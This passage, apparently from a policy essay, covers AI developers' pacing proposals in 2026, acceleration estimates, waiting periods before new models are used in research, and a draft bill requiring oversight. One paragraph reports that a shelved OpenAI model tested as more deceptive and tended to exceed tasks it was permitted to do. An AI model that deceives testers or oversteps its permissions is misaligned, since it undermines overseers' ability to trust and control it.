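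Studies offer indirect evidence on whether customers would reject a less dogmatic model, meaning one that presents several views and admits uncertainty. The flattering chatbot made people more willing to confide in AI than the neutral one did, and some users of the Socratic writing tool found its questions repetitive. Developers might therefore lose some users by challenging them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules requiring balance on contested questions, and Alberto judges that these two companies dominate the frontier. Balance has evidently not kept them from succeeding, though it may not have helped either. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that they also compete to automate valuable work for businesses, and a firm buying a coding assistant has little reason to care about the assistant's view of moral realism.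 A developer could test whether balance loses paying users by randomly varying how firmly a model answers moral questions and comparing how many users keep paying.

If restraint turned out to be a large competitive disadvantage, the leading developers might agree to accept it together. In the debate with Shah, Dai objected that the technology could leak or be reinvented by smaller companies, which would then give users what the large ones withheld.

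### The pacing proposals of 2026

By late 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly called for a slower pace. In his September essay, Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed that the industry should slow down, although The Business Times noted that competition law might prevent companies from coordinating their pace.

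Meanwhile, AI development was speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, an independent research group, found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is uncertain, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives its range as about 1.3 to 3 times. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal.

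In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. This shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release even if no rival does the same. But OpenAI had test results to act on, and tests for deception would not reveal a model's sincere mistake about whether programs can suffer.

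Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, so that people can study each model before it helps build the next.

The draft SAFE AI Act would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would let a government body require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and require companies to keep meaningful human oversight. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028, probably after the arrival of the AI researchers that the AI Futures Project expects.

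All these measures aim at safety and security, and time for reflection on values comes up mostly in passing. In his September essay, Amodei mentions that a slower pace would allow "necessary public deliberations" about how society uses AI, but the extra year or two he hopes for is mainly for alignment research. In its November statement, OpenAI calls for limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people and leaves society to set them. Its stated reason is human control, but a smaller gap would also help people judge an AI's philosophical arguments. OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* was more direct, favouring a gradual transition partly so that people could work out together what they want "while the stakes are relatively low".

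People who want time for philosophy could use the delays that others impose for safety, without holding up the developer any longer. During a 60-day wait, for instance, evaluators could ask the new model about digital minds and other open moral questions, compare its answers with its predecessor's, and publish the differences before millions of people started asking it for advice.
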